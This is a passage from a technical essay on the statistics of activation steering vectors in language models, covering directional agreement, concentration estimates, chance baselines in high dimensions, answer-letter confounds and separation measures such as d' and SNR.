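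κ ≈ R(p − R²) / (1 − R²)

In one of their checks, with 1,000 coordinates and a true κ of 800, the formula gave 800.13. Two approximations from Mardia and Jupp's textbook *Directional Statistics* gave 1,121 and 777, because they suit only values of R near 1 or near 0. *On maximum likelihood estimation of the concentration parameter of von Mises–Fisher distributions* (Hornik and Grün, 2013) later proved a limit on the newer formula's error. For p = 4,096 the limit is about R/2, which is negligible for a κ in the thousands. For more precision, *A short note on parameter approximation for von Mises-Fisher distributions* (Sra, 2012) recommends refining the estimate with a few steps of Newton's method, a standard way to solve equations numerically.

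With 4,096 coordinates, an R of 0.3 corresponds to a κ of about 1,350, and an R of 0.5 to about 2,730. Despite their size, these values don't indicate a tight cluster. In three dimensions, an R of 0.5 corresponds to a κ of only about 1.8. In 4,096 dimensions, nearly all directions are almost at right angles to μ, so the density has to rise very steeply toward μ to produce even a moderate R.

This makes κ a poor measure for comparing models of different sizes. An R of 0.5 in a model with 2,048 coordinates gives a κ of about 1,365, and an R of 0.3 in a model with 4,096 coordinates gives nearly the same κ.

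Within one model, κ ranks behaviors exactly as R does, because the Bessel ratio that relates them is strictly increasing, as Hornik and Grün note. Replacing R with κ would therefore leave any rank correlation with steerability unchanged. An ordinary correlation could change, because κ grows faster than R when R is large, but κ adds no information about the behaviors.

### What the distribution adds

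A fitted distribution assigns a likelihood to the data, which makes it possible to compare one-cluster and two-cluster descriptions. It also gives confidence intervals for μ and κ. Kulkarni mentions two standard tests for directions on a circle, which have counterparts on the sphere. The Rayleigh test checks whether the directions could be uniform, and the Watson–Williams test checks whether two groups share a mean direction. A test like Watson–Williams could compare pairs whose positive answer is A with pairs whose positive answer is B.

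Some of this is possible without a distribution. In many dimensions, the random errors in the average are nearly at right angles to the true mean direction. If R now stands for the value one would get from unlimited data, the cosine between the mean direction of n differences and the true one is roughly

1 / √(1 + (1 − R²) / (nR²))

For an R of 0.3, this comes to 0.95 with 100 pairs and 0.98 with 250. For an R of 0.1, even 250 pairs give only about 0.85. A behavior with low agreement therefore needs more pairs to give a stable steering vector, and a vector computed from too few could fail for that reason alone. In Braun's data, the vectors for most of the 36 datasets reached a cosine above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150, measured against a vector from 500 pairs because the true direction is unknown. The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, which makes these cosines slightly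 too high.

The von Mises-Fisher distribution also assumes that differences are symmetric around μ, so the part of a difference perpendicular to μ is equally likely to point in any direction within the other 4,095 dimensions. Activation differences may well violate this assumption, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Later comparisons therefore need an effective dimension.

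The spread of the cosines to μ provides an easy check on the assumption. Under the distribution, their variance is approximately (1 − R²)² / (p(1 + R²)). For p = 4,096 and R = 0.3, the standard deviation is only 0.014, so nearly all the differences should have a cosine between 0.26 and 0.34. If some have a cosine of 0.6 and others 0, the distribution doesn't fit, and its intervals and tests are unreliable. R still correctly describes the average, because the identities above hold for any set of vectors.

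### Clusters with the same average

Very different sets of directions can have the same average cosine. Suppose that half of the differences point east and half point north. The average arrow points northeast, 45 degrees away from every difference, but its length R is 0.71, which seems to indicate strong agreement.

In two dimensions, the individual cosines would help to tell this from a single cluster, which would contain differences close to the mean direction. In 4,096 dimensions they don't help. If a single von Mises-Fisher cluster has an R of 0.71, almost every difference in it is also about 45 degrees from the mean, because the remaining part of each vector has so many directions available. The cosines between pairs of differences do reveal the clusters:

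| | One diffuse cluster, R = 0.71 | Two tight clusters at right angles, R = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines to the mean direction | all near 0.71 | all 0.71 |
| Mean pairwise cosine | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Individual pairwise cosines | all near 0.5 | about half are 1, the rest 0 |

A histogram of the pairwise cosines is therefore more informative than their average. Braun defines the cosines between each activation difference and the steering vector, and those between pairs of differences, and recommends looking at the distributions of both as well as their means.

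When two equally large clusters point in opposite directions, the arrows cancel and R is 0. The mean direction is then undefined, and Kulkarni warns that software should not silently report one. The lava that Fisher studied had this pattern. According to Mardia, some flows were magnetized along the Earth's present field and others against it, which suggested that the field had reversed. Someone who knew only that R was near 0 could have concluded that the directions were random.

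Real clusters are rarely the same size. If a share q of the differences points one way and the rest point exactly the opposite way, R equals |2q − 1|. An R of 0.5 could then mean that 75 percent of the differences match the mean direction exactly and 25 percent point the opposite way. It could also mean that every difference is 60 degrees from the mean direction, in which case none of them points against it.

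### Answer letters as a source of clusters

Balanced answer letters produce two clusters by design. If b is again the effect of the behavior and u is the effect of the letter B compared with A, one cluster lies at b + u, the other lies at b − u, and the steering vector is b.

Suppose also that b and u are at right angles. Each difference then has length √(|b|² + |u|²), and its cosine to the steering vector is

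|b| / √(|b|² + |u|²)

The cosine between the two clusters is (|b|² − |u|²) / (|b|² + |u|²). Both depend only on how long the letter component is relative to the behavior component:

| Length of u relative to b | Directional agreement | Cosine between the clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.32 | −0.80 |

When the components are equally long, the activation differences form the two clusters at right angles described above. When the letter component is twice as long, directional agreement is only 0.45, even though the behavior has the same effect in every pair and there is no noise.

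The letter component in Llama 2 is probably not small, because the letters separated clearly in Panickssery and colleagues' plots. The same algebra applies to datasets with the answers "Yes" and "No", where u is the effect of one word compared with the other. Braun's 36 datasets include both formats, so the format may explain some of the variation in agreement across datasets.

If u has about the same length in every dataset, agreement rises with the length of b, which is the length of the steering vector. Ranking behaviors by agreement would then partly rank them by vector length, which also affects steerability.

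Poorly balanced letters instead make agreement too high. Suppose the behavior has no effect on the activations, so b is zero, and B is the positive answer in 80 percent of the pairs. The steering vector then points along u. Its cosine with 80 percent of the differences is 1, and its cosine with the rest is −1, so directional agreement is 0.6. If B is always the positive answer, agreement is 1. An experimenter who did not balance the letters could mistake a pure letter effect for an unusually consistent behavior.

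The experimenter knows which letter was positive in each pair, and can therefore estimate the letter component by averaging the differences separately for the A pairs and the B pairs. Half the sum of the two averages estimates b, and half their difference (B minus A) estimates u. Subtracting u from the B pairs and adding it to the A pairs leaves the behavior component and whatever is specific to each question.

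Measuring agreement within each letter group can be misleading. In the next table, each pair also has a question-specific component, which is different in every pair and averages out over many pairs. All components are at right angles to each other, and the first column gives their lengths.

| Behavior, letter, question | All pairs together | Within each letter group | After removing the letter component |
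|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0, 2, 2 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

The last row has no behavior component, yet agreement within the groups is 0.71 because all the differences in a group contain the same letter component. Removing the letter component gives the correct answer in all three rows, but it assumes that the behavior and letter effects add. If the behavior has a different effect for A than for B, half the sum of the averages blends the two effects and the subtraction hides the conflict between them. In that case, the cosine between the two group averages is also worth reporting.

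### Distributions for clustered or uneven differences

Several other distributions describe patterns that the von Mises-Fisher distribution can't. Sra's review lists their densities, shown here without normalizing constants. In these densities, c sets how strongly directions concentrate around μ, and K and A are symmetric matrices.

| Distribution | Density proportional to | Pattern it suits | Treats x and −x differently |
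|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | exp(c(μ · x)²) | two opposite clusters, or a band at right angles to μ if c is negative | no |
| Bingham | exp(xᵀKx) | several axes with different amounts of spread | no |
| Kent | exp(c μ · x + xᵀAx), with Aμ = 0 | one mean direction with uneven spread around it | yes |
| Mixture of von Mises-Fisher | weighted sum of their densities | several clusters, each with its own μ and κ | yes |

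The Watson distribution suits vectors that cluster in two opposite directions because squaring the dot product gives x and −x the same density. One estimates its axis from the average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, which don't change when a vector changes sign. For positive c, the axis is the direction whose squared cosines with the vectors have the largest average. Kulkarni uses this approach for nerve fibers in brain scans, where opposite directions describe the same fiber orientation.

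For activation differences, however, the sign matters because it distinguishes adding a behavior from removing it, and a Watson axis has no sign. With balanced letters, the axis may also not correspond to the behavior. If the letter component is twice as long as the behavior component, the average squared cosine is 0.8 along the letter direction and 0.2 along the behavior direction, so the fitted Watson axis would be the letter direction.

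The Bingham distribution has the same problem with signs. The Kent distribution avoids it and can describe differences that share a mean direction but vary more in some directions than in others. If the spread is uneven enough, the Kent density has two peaks, one on either side of the mean direction, the pattern that balanced letters produce. Both distributions use a symmetric matrix of parameters, which for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million separate entries, far too many to estimate from 250 differences. An experimenter would first have to project the differences onto a few directions, and the result would depend on the directions chosen.

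Mixtures are more practical, since each cluster needs only a weight, a mean direction and a concentration κ. Banerjee and colleagues fit them by using the current estimates to compute the probability that each vector belongs to each cluster. They then update each cluster's weight, mean direction and κ, counting every vector in proportion to those probabilities, and repeat both steps until the estimates settle. They developed the method for documents and gene data. One of their test sets had 300 documents with 5,471 coordinates each, which is close in size to a typical set of activation differences. *The Multivariate Watson Distribution* (2011) describes a similar method for mixtures of Watson distributions that puts a vector and its opposite in the same cluster.

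A mixture isn't necessary for answer letters, because the experimenter already knows which group each pair belongs to. It is more useful for unlabeled groups, such as those in a dataset that combines two behaviors the model represents separately. Myopic reward may be one such dataset, since its steering slopes formed two clusters. Fitting a mixture to its activation differences could show whether they also form two clusters.

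Braun compares steerability with the mean cosine between the activation differences and the steering vector, without removing the component due to the answer letter. A low mean cosine can therefore come from scattered differences, a few distinct clusters, or a large effect of the answer letter.

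## What counts as strong agreement in thousands of dimensions

The cosine between two vectors is hard to interpret without knowing what chance alone would produce, and that depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, 40 percent of random pairs have a cosine of at least 0.3, which means they are within 73 degrees of each other. Random vectors practically never reach 0.3 in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B Chat.

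### Cosines between random directions

The cosine between two random unit vectors in p dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√p. If we rotate the coordinate system so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's p coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/p. For p = 4,096, the standard deviation is 0.016, and about 95 percent of random pairs have cosines between −0.031 and 0.031, which puts them within two degrees of a right angle.

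Mathematicians call this crowding concentration of measure. In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) give the exact density of the angle θ between two random directions in p dimensions, which is proportional to (sin θ)^(p − 2). In two dimensions the exponent is 0, so all angles are equally likely. In thousands of dimensions the density is close to zero except near 90 degrees. Cai and colleagues prove that the probability of an angle at least ε away from 90 degrees is at most K√p (cos ε)^(p − 2), where K is a constant. An angle with a cosine of 0.3 is about 17 degrees away from 90 degrees, and for p = 4,096 this makes (cos ε)^(p − 2) about 10⁻⁸⁴.

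Studies of steering vectors often use 1/√p as the chance level. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) do so in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* when they compare vectors built from text with vectors built from images. In their models, the chance level is between 0.014 and 0.018.

### Why small samples agree too well

The mean resultant length R has a different chance level, which depends on the number of vectors. In the expansion n²R² = n + Σ xᵢ · xⱼ, the dot products average zero for random directions, so R² averages 1/n and R is about 1/√n. That is 0.063 for 250 random directions and 0.32 for 10. This bias comes from comparing vectors with a mean that contains them, and it also affects directional agreement.

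Let R₀ be the value of R that unlimited pairs would give. With n independent pairs, R² averages R₀² + (1 − R₀²)/n. The simplest correction is the mean pairwise cosine, which averages R₀² at any sample size. Its square root estimates R₀. In small samples the mean pairwise cosine can be negative, in which case the data show no common direction.

Another remedy is to compute the steering vector from some pairs and the cosines from others. If the directions are random, these held-out cosines average zero. Otherwise they are slightly too low, because a vector computed from a limited number of pairs differs from the true direction by some angle. They average R₀ times the cosine of that angle.

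| R₀ | Pairs in the vector | R on the same pairs | Mean cosine on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0 | 250 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 250 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 250 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

With 10 pairs, R is almost the same whether there is a weak common direction or none. Braun used 250 pairs, enough that the bias in R matters only for behaviors with very low agreement.

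Label shuffling estimates the chance level from the data. The experimenter swaps the positive and negative labels in a random selection of pairs, which reverses the sign of those differences, and then recomputes R. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large R becomes when the labels carry no information. The shuffled R² again averages 1/n, but its spread depends on how these particular differences vary, unlike the spread given by a formula for random directions.

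### The Rayleigh test

The Rayleigh test, which checks whether directions could be uniform, uses the statistic npR². If p is fixed and n is large, uniform directions give this statistic a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom. Cutting, Paindaveine and Verdebout (2015), in *Testing uniformity on high-dimensional spheres against monotone rotationally symmetric alternatives*, study a standardized version for high dimensions:

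z = (npR² − p) / √(2p) = (nR² − 1) √(p/2)

For uniform directions, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution when n and p are both large, whichever is larger, so the approximation suits 250 pairs with 4,096 coordinates each. In simulations with 30, 100 or 400 vectors and as many dimensions, the test rejected uniformity about as often as the theory predicts. Cutting and colleagues also prove that no test that treats all directions alike has more power against slight von Mises-Fisher departures from uniformity in an unknown direction.

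That power makes the test a poor guide to importance. Suppose that 250 activation differences have an R of 0.066. Then nR² is 1.089, and

z = 0.089 × √2048 ≈ 4.0

Uniformly random directions would produce a value this high about 3 times in 100,000. But the mean pairwise cosine is only 0.00036, so R₀ is about 0.019, and the common direction accounts for less than 0.04 percent of the squared length of a typical difference. Such a small excess is significant only because, in so many dimensions, chance values of R stay within about 0.0007 of 0.0632.

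The concentration κ depends on a model's width, and chance adds to this problem. For small R, κ is roughly pR, so fitting a von Mises-Fisher distribution to 250 random directions gives a κ of about 260 in a model with 4,096 coordinates and about 130 in one with 2,048, although neither set has any real concentration. According to Cutting and colleagues, the smallest κ that the Rayleigh test can detect grows in proportion to p^(3/4)/√n. This expression equals 32 for 4,096 coordinates and 250 pairs, but at the 5 percent level the test would detect a true κ of that size only about 17 percent of the time.

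### Activations vary in few directions

Both 1/√p and the Rayleigh test assume isotropy, meaning that all directions are equally likely by chance, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) treats agreement above the isotropic chance level as weak evidence, because almost any structure in the data would produce it.

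The effective dimension measures how unevenly the variance is spread. A common definition is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions of the data, then

D = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

D is 4,096 if all 4,096 variances are equal, and 1 if one direction has all the variance. D also determines how much cosines vary by chance. For two independent random vectors with these variances, the mean squared dot product is Σ λᵢ², and the mean squared length of each vector is Σ λᵢ. The mean squared cosine is therefore about 1/D, and random cosines have a standard deviation of about 1/√D. With an effective dimension of 50, the standard deviation is 0.14, nine times that of isotropic vectors with 4,096 coordinates. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimates effective dimension from the measured spread of chance cosines.

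Measured effective dimensions are often below 50. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that activations at the last token before the model's reply had effective dimensions of 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 14.7 in OLMo-3-7B. At the last token of the request, the values were between 42 and 97. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) found about 10 effective dimensions in the middle layers of a small 12-layer model with 768 coordinates, and 70 or more in the last layer. Larger models don't necessarily have more effective dimensions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) examined 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that the effective dimension of the subspaces closest to the prediction did not rise with width. The isotropic chance level does fall as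 models get wider, so it becomes less appropriate for such subspaces.

These values describe activations, while directional agreement concerns activation differences, whose effective dimension can be higher or lower. Subtraction removes variation that both members of a pair share, but balanced answer letters put much of the remaining variance along a single axis. An experimenter should therefore compute D from the differences, after subtracting their mean.

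A low effective dimension changes the chance level for a single cosine far more than it changes the chance level for R. The next table is for differences that vary equally in D directions and not at all in the others.

| Effective dimension | Spread of a single random cosine | R that 250 random differences exceed 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.064 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.086 |
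| 1 | 1.00 | 0.124 |

An R of 0.066 is four standard deviations from chance in the first row but unremarkable in the second, where replacing p with 50 in the Rayleigh formula gives a z of only 0.4. Even in the last row, where all differences lie on one axis and only their signs vary, R rarely exceeds 0.124 by chance. An R of 0.3 from 250 independent pairs therefore can't be due to sampling chance, however unevenly the activations vary. A single cosine, such as that between two steering vectors, is easier to mistake for real agreement. At an effective dimension of 10, chance often produces a cosine of about 0.3.

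The effective dimension also changes from layer to layer. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the same shuffling procedure at every layer of several models and found that chance results spread most widely where the effective dimension was lowest. The rank correlation between spread and effective dimension ranged from −0.78 to −0.98 across models. Comparing agreement across layers therefore requires a separate chance level for each layer.

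### Shuffled vectors can resemble the real one

Instead of shuffling labels, an experimenter can draw random vectors with the same covariance as the data. These vectors test whether any typical direction would have the same effect, whereas shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure would produce the effect without the information in the labels. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains this difference for experiments that intervene on activations.

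In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how closely several kinds of random vector resemble a real steering vector. They built the real vector from 128 pairs about sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and drew 320 random vectors of each kind.

| Random vectors | Standard deviation of their cosine with the steering vector |
|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 |
| Within the eight directions of greatest activation variance | 0.34 |
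| Built from the same pairs with random signs | 0.58 |

The cosine between random vectors in an eight-dimensional space has a standard deviation of 1/√8, or about 0.35. The second row is close to this, which suggests that the steering vector lay almost entirely within those eight of the model's thousands of dimensions.

The third row may seem surprising, because shuffling should destroy the common direction. It does shrink the component along the steering vector, by a factor of about √n. But it shrinks the rest of the average by a similar factor, so the ratio between them stays about the same. Luo and colleagues derive that the cosines spread by approximately

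A = rms(dᵢ · v/|v|) / rms(|dᵢ|)

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. A is close to directional agreement, except that it squares the components and gives longer differences more weight. In this dataset it was 0.61. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, the spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and using more pairs would not reduce it. The more consistently the differences line up, the more a shuffled vector tends to point along the real one or directly against it.

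About a quarter of the shuffled vectors here had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, which limits experiments that rescale shuffled vectors and steer with them. It doesn't undermine shuffling as a test of R, because that test uses the length of the average. With 128 pairs and an R of 0.6, the shuffled averages would typically have a length of only about 0.09.

### Outlier coordinates and the choice of inner product

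Sometimes a few coordinates dominate every cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to three "rogue" dimensions often did so in models such as BERT and GPT-2, although these were not the dimensions that mattered most to the models' behavior. Reblitz-Richardson found the same problem in newer models, tracing 59 percent of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B to one coordinate and 32 percent in Llama-3.1-8B to another. For random vectors with matching covariance, the 95th percentile of the cosine was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3, which has no such coordinate. Even a cosine of 0.99 is therefore uninformative in Qwen. Two distinct steering directions in that model, one from ethics questions and one from other moral content, had a cosine of 0.90.

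Zeng and colleagues center activations by subtracting the average activation. They do this because all activations share a large component, which gave even randomly chosen raw activations a mean cosine of about 0.75 in their data. Activation differences don't need centering, since the shared component cancels in the subtraction. Centering the differences would be a mistake when measuring agreement, because it would subtract their mean, which is the steering vector.

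Standardizing divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates merely because of its scale. In Reblitz-Richardson's data this raised the effective dimension from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. Whitening goes further and also removes correlations between coordinates. It replaces the ordinary cosine of x and y with

xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y / √((xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)(yᵀ Σ⁻¹ y))

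where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The inverse gives little weight to directions in which activations vary a lot and much weight to those in which they hardly vary.

This inverse is difficult to estimate. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) computes Σ from 600 activations per layer and adds 0.001 to each diagonal entry. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, 600 activations leave at least 3,497 directions with an estimated variance of zero. The added constant alone determines how much these directions count, and if it is small, they can dominate the result. Standardizing is safer with a few hundred pairs because it estimates only one number per coordinate.

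These adjustments can change the result completely. For example, the differences (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but dividing the first coordinate by 10 turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that such a change of coordinates need not affect what a network computes, because the next layer's weights can compensate. The slope g · v, which gives the steering effect to first order, also stays the same, because the gradient's first coordinate is multiplied by 10 when the steering vector's is divided by 10. The same steering effect can therefore occur with very different cosines, and no inner product is correct for every purpose. Researchers should at least choose one before looking at steerability and report whether standardizing changes the ranking of behaviors.

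Chance levels can also put different models on a common scale. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that a network's width and depth distort raw similarity scores. It rescales each score so that anything within the range produced by shuffled data counts as 0 and perfect similarity counts as 1. Rescaling R the same way would allow fairer comparisons between models than κ does.

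### How averaging recovers a weak signal

An agreement well above chance can still look low. Whether a low value makes for a bad steering vector depends on what the rest of each difference consists of. The simplest model splits each difference into a shared signal b and noise eᵢ:

dᵢ = b + eᵢ

Suppose that the noise is independent from pair to pair, averages zero, has a typical length σ and is nearly at right angles to b. The cosine between a single difference and the true direction is then about

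R₀ = |b| / √(|b|² + σ²)

In the steering vector, b keeps its full length, while the noise shrinks to about σ/√n because the independent errors partly cancel. The cosine between the steering vector and the true direction is therefore

|b| / √(|b|² + σ²/n)

This is the earlier formula for the accuracy of a mean direction, written in terms of signal and noise. When R₀ is 0.1, the noise in each difference is about ten times as long as the signal, but averaging 250 differences reduces it to 0.63 times the length of the signal. The steering vector therefore has a cosine of 0.85 with the true direction, even though directional agreement in the same data would be only about 0.12. An experimenter who rejected the vector because of this low agreement would discard a fairly accurate estimate.

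*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* tests whether agreement tracks recovery using artificial activations, where the true direction is known. Each activation combines that direction with a random selection of other features. Across many such datasets, directional agreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the cosine between the steering vector and the true direction. The formula predicts a strong correlation because, for a fixed number of pairs, recovery always rises with R₀. The experiment supports using agreement to rank vectors by accuracy, but a low-ranked vector may still be accurate enough to use.

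Real data can violate the model. For example, every pair may contain the same error, which averaging doesn't reduce. If that error is as long as the signal and at right angles to it, the cosine between the average difference and the true direction can't exceed 0.71, however many pairs the experimenter adds. The error also raises directional agreement because it makes the differences more alike.

Near-duplicate questions cause a different problem, because their noise is not independent. If 250 questions consist of 25 groups of ten virtually identical ones, they provide only as much information as 25 independent pairs. For an R₀ of 0.1, this lowers the steering vector's cosine with the true direction from 0.85 to 0.45. Language models wrote the questions in most of these datasets, so some repetition is likely. Duplicates also inflate R relative to its usual chance level, and label shuffling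 accounts for this only if the experimenter flips each group as a whole.

### Braun's convergence experiment

The signal-plus-noise model helps interpret Braun's finding that, in most of the 36 datasets, vectors computed from 150 pairs had an average cosine above 0.95 with a reference vector computed from 500 pairs. Each average is over 25 random subsets of those same 500 pairs.

Because of this overlap, the two vectors would agree to some extent even if the differences were pure noise. Suppose a subset has k of the n pairs, with mean v_k, and the reference is v_n. The subset contributes a share k/n of the reference, and the other pairs are unrelated to it. The dot product v_k · v_n is then about (k/n)|v_k|², or σ²/n. Since the two vectors have lengths σ/√k and σ/√n, their cosine is

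(σ²/n) / (σ/√k × σ/√n) = √(k/n)

Without a signal, the cosine is 0.55 for a subset of 150 of the 500 pairs. With a signal, it rises to √((|b|² + σ²/n) / (|b|² + σ²/k)), which gives the following values for subsets of 150.

| R₀ | Cosine with the 500-pair reference | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

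The overlap greatly exaggerates accuracy when the signal is weak but only slightly when it is strong. Braun's result of 0.95 is far above what noise would produce and corresponds to an R₀ of about 0.2 under this model. So in most of the 36 datasets, 150 pairs locate the average difference well, even though individual differences may be nearly 80 degrees from it. We can't conclude from convergence alone that this average represents the behavior, because errors shared by all pairs converge just as quickly.

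Comparing vectors from two separate halves of the data avoids the overlap. Pure noise then gives a cosine of 0 on average, and a real signal gives roughly the square of each half's cosine with the true direction. Zeng and colleagues report such split-half cosines, most of them at least 0.91. If each half contains 50 of their 100 pairs, 0.91 implies a cosine with the true direction of about 0.95 for each half and 0.98 for the full vector. However, their text pairs are unusually uniform. Every pair uses the same template, and its two sentences differ only in the last word, as in "a person is happy" and "a person is sad".

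Vectors computed from very small samples are much less stable. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 pairs varied so widely that the variation hid the differences between types of prompt. Vectors from 200 to 500 pairs had cosines above 0.99 with each other. But each dataset has only about 1,000 examples, so the larger samples must have shared many pairs.

Braun also repeated the convergence experiment with subsets of 10 to 100 pairs. The vectors generally converged faster for more steerable datasets. Under the signal-plus-noise model, R₀ determines both how fast the vectors converge and how strongly the directions agree, so this pattern is not independent evidence that agreement predicts steerability.

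## How directional agreement differs from separation, length and dimension

Directional agreement compares each positive activation with its own negative partner. Several other measures compare the positive activations as a group with the negative ones, and the two approaches can give opposite results. Suppose a diet takes exactly 2 kg off everyone in a group whose weights vary by about 15 kg. Weighing each person before and after would show a perfectly consistent effect, but someone who had only the two lists of weights, without names, would barely notice a difference.

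### Separation along the difference-of-means line

Braun measures separation on the difference-of-means line, which runs through the mean negative and the mean positive activation. If a₀ is the midpoint between these means and v is the steering vector, an activation a has the line coordinate

t = 2 (a − a₀) · v / |v|²

The negative mean lies at t = −1 and the positive mean at t = +1. Adding λv to an activation raises t by 2λ, so a multiplier of 1 moves the negative mean exactly onto the positive one. (Braun's symbol for this coordinate is κ, but it has nothing to do with the concentration of a von Mises-Fisher distribution.)

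The discriminability index d' divides the distance between the means by the typical spread within the classes:

d' = |v| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

Here σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances of the positive and negative activations along the line. If both classes are bell-shaped with equal spread, a d' of 1 leaves 31 percent of activations on the wrong side of the midpoint, and a d' of 4 leaves about 2 percent. Braun found that d' correlated with all three of the other overlap measures he compared it with. He prefers d' because it also reflects the width of the gap between classes that don't overlap.

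### The signal-to-noise ratio

Because d' uses only positions on the line, variation at right angles to it has no effect. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* includes variation in every direction:

SNR = |v|² / W

W is the variance of the positive activations summed over all coordinates, plus the same sum for the negative activations. If a fraction f of this variance lies along the difference-of-means line, the two measures are related by

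SNR = f d'² / 2

When d' is 4, the SNR is 4 if half of the variance lies along the line, but only 0.08 if 1 percent does. A behavior can therefore have well-separated classes and still have a low SNR.

### What pairing adds

Re-pairing the examples changes directional agreement but not the steering vector. It also leaves d' and SNR unchanged, because both use only the means and variances of the two classes. A short derivation shows how strongly directional agreement depends on the pairing.

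Write each activation as its class mean plus a deviation e. The activation difference for pair i is then

dᵢ = v + eᵢ⁺ − eᵢ⁻

This is the signal-plus-noise model again, with v as the signal and eᵢ⁺ − eᵢ⁻ as the noise. If the two deviations are independent, their variances add up, and the squared length of the noise averages W. Directional agreement is then about

|v| / √(|v|² + W) = √(SNR / (1 + SNR))

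An SNR of 1/3 therefore gives an agreement of 0.5.

Members of a contrastive pair contain the same question, however, so their deviations are unlikely to be independent. Whatever they share cancels in the subtraction. Let ρ be the correlation between the deviations, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they are exactly opposite. The noise then has an average squared length of (1 − ρ)W, and agreement becomes

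√(SNR / (SNR + 1 − ρ))

| SNR | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Balanced answer letters contribute a negative correlation. When the positive input ends in B, the negative one ends in A, so the letter pushes the two activations in opposite directions and its effect doubles in the difference. If the letter were the only source of variation, ρ would be −1. In multiple-choice data, the shared question raises agreement and the letters lower it, so agreement can be higher or lower than it would be for independent activations. Given measurements of both SNR and agreement, an experimenter can solve the formula for ρ. For example, an SNR of 0.1 and an agreement of 0.5 imply a ρ of 0.7.

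Two invented behaviors, each with a steering vector v of length 1, show how much the measures can differ. For behavior A, the questions spread the activations along the line with a standard deviation of 5, but each positive activation equals its negative partner plus v. For behavior B, the activations vary by only 0.1 along the line, but each also has independent noise of length 5 spread over many other directions. The values assume an unlimited number of pairs.

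| | Behavior A | Behavior B |
|---|---|---|
| d' | 0.2 | 10 |
| SNR | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Directional agreement | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Agreement after random re-pairing | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The two classes of behavior A overlap almost completely, yet adding v to any negative activation gives exactly its positive partner. For behavior B, an activation's position on the line identifies its class almost without error, but adding v leaves a negative activation about 7 units away from its partner. SNR can't distinguish the two behaviors because it counts all variation the same way, whatever its direction and whether or not partners share it.

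### Trained classifiers and Cover's theorem

Another line can separate the classes better than the difference-of-means line. Suppose the class means differ by 1 unit east and 1 unit north, and that within each class the activations have a standard deviation of 10 units from east to west but only 0.1 from north to south. Then d' is 0.2 along the northeast line through the means and 10 along the north-south axis.

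Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds such directions by computing

w ∝ Σ⁻¹v

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. It favors directions in which the means differ by a lot relative to the spread. Logistic regression, another common classifier, instead searches for the direction that best predicts the labels. Braun trained both kinds of classifier on 500 positive and 500 negative activations for each of his 36 datasets, then projected the same activations onto the resulting directions. In his examples the classes barely overlapped along the logistic direction and not at all along the LDA direction, even for behaviors that were hard to steer.

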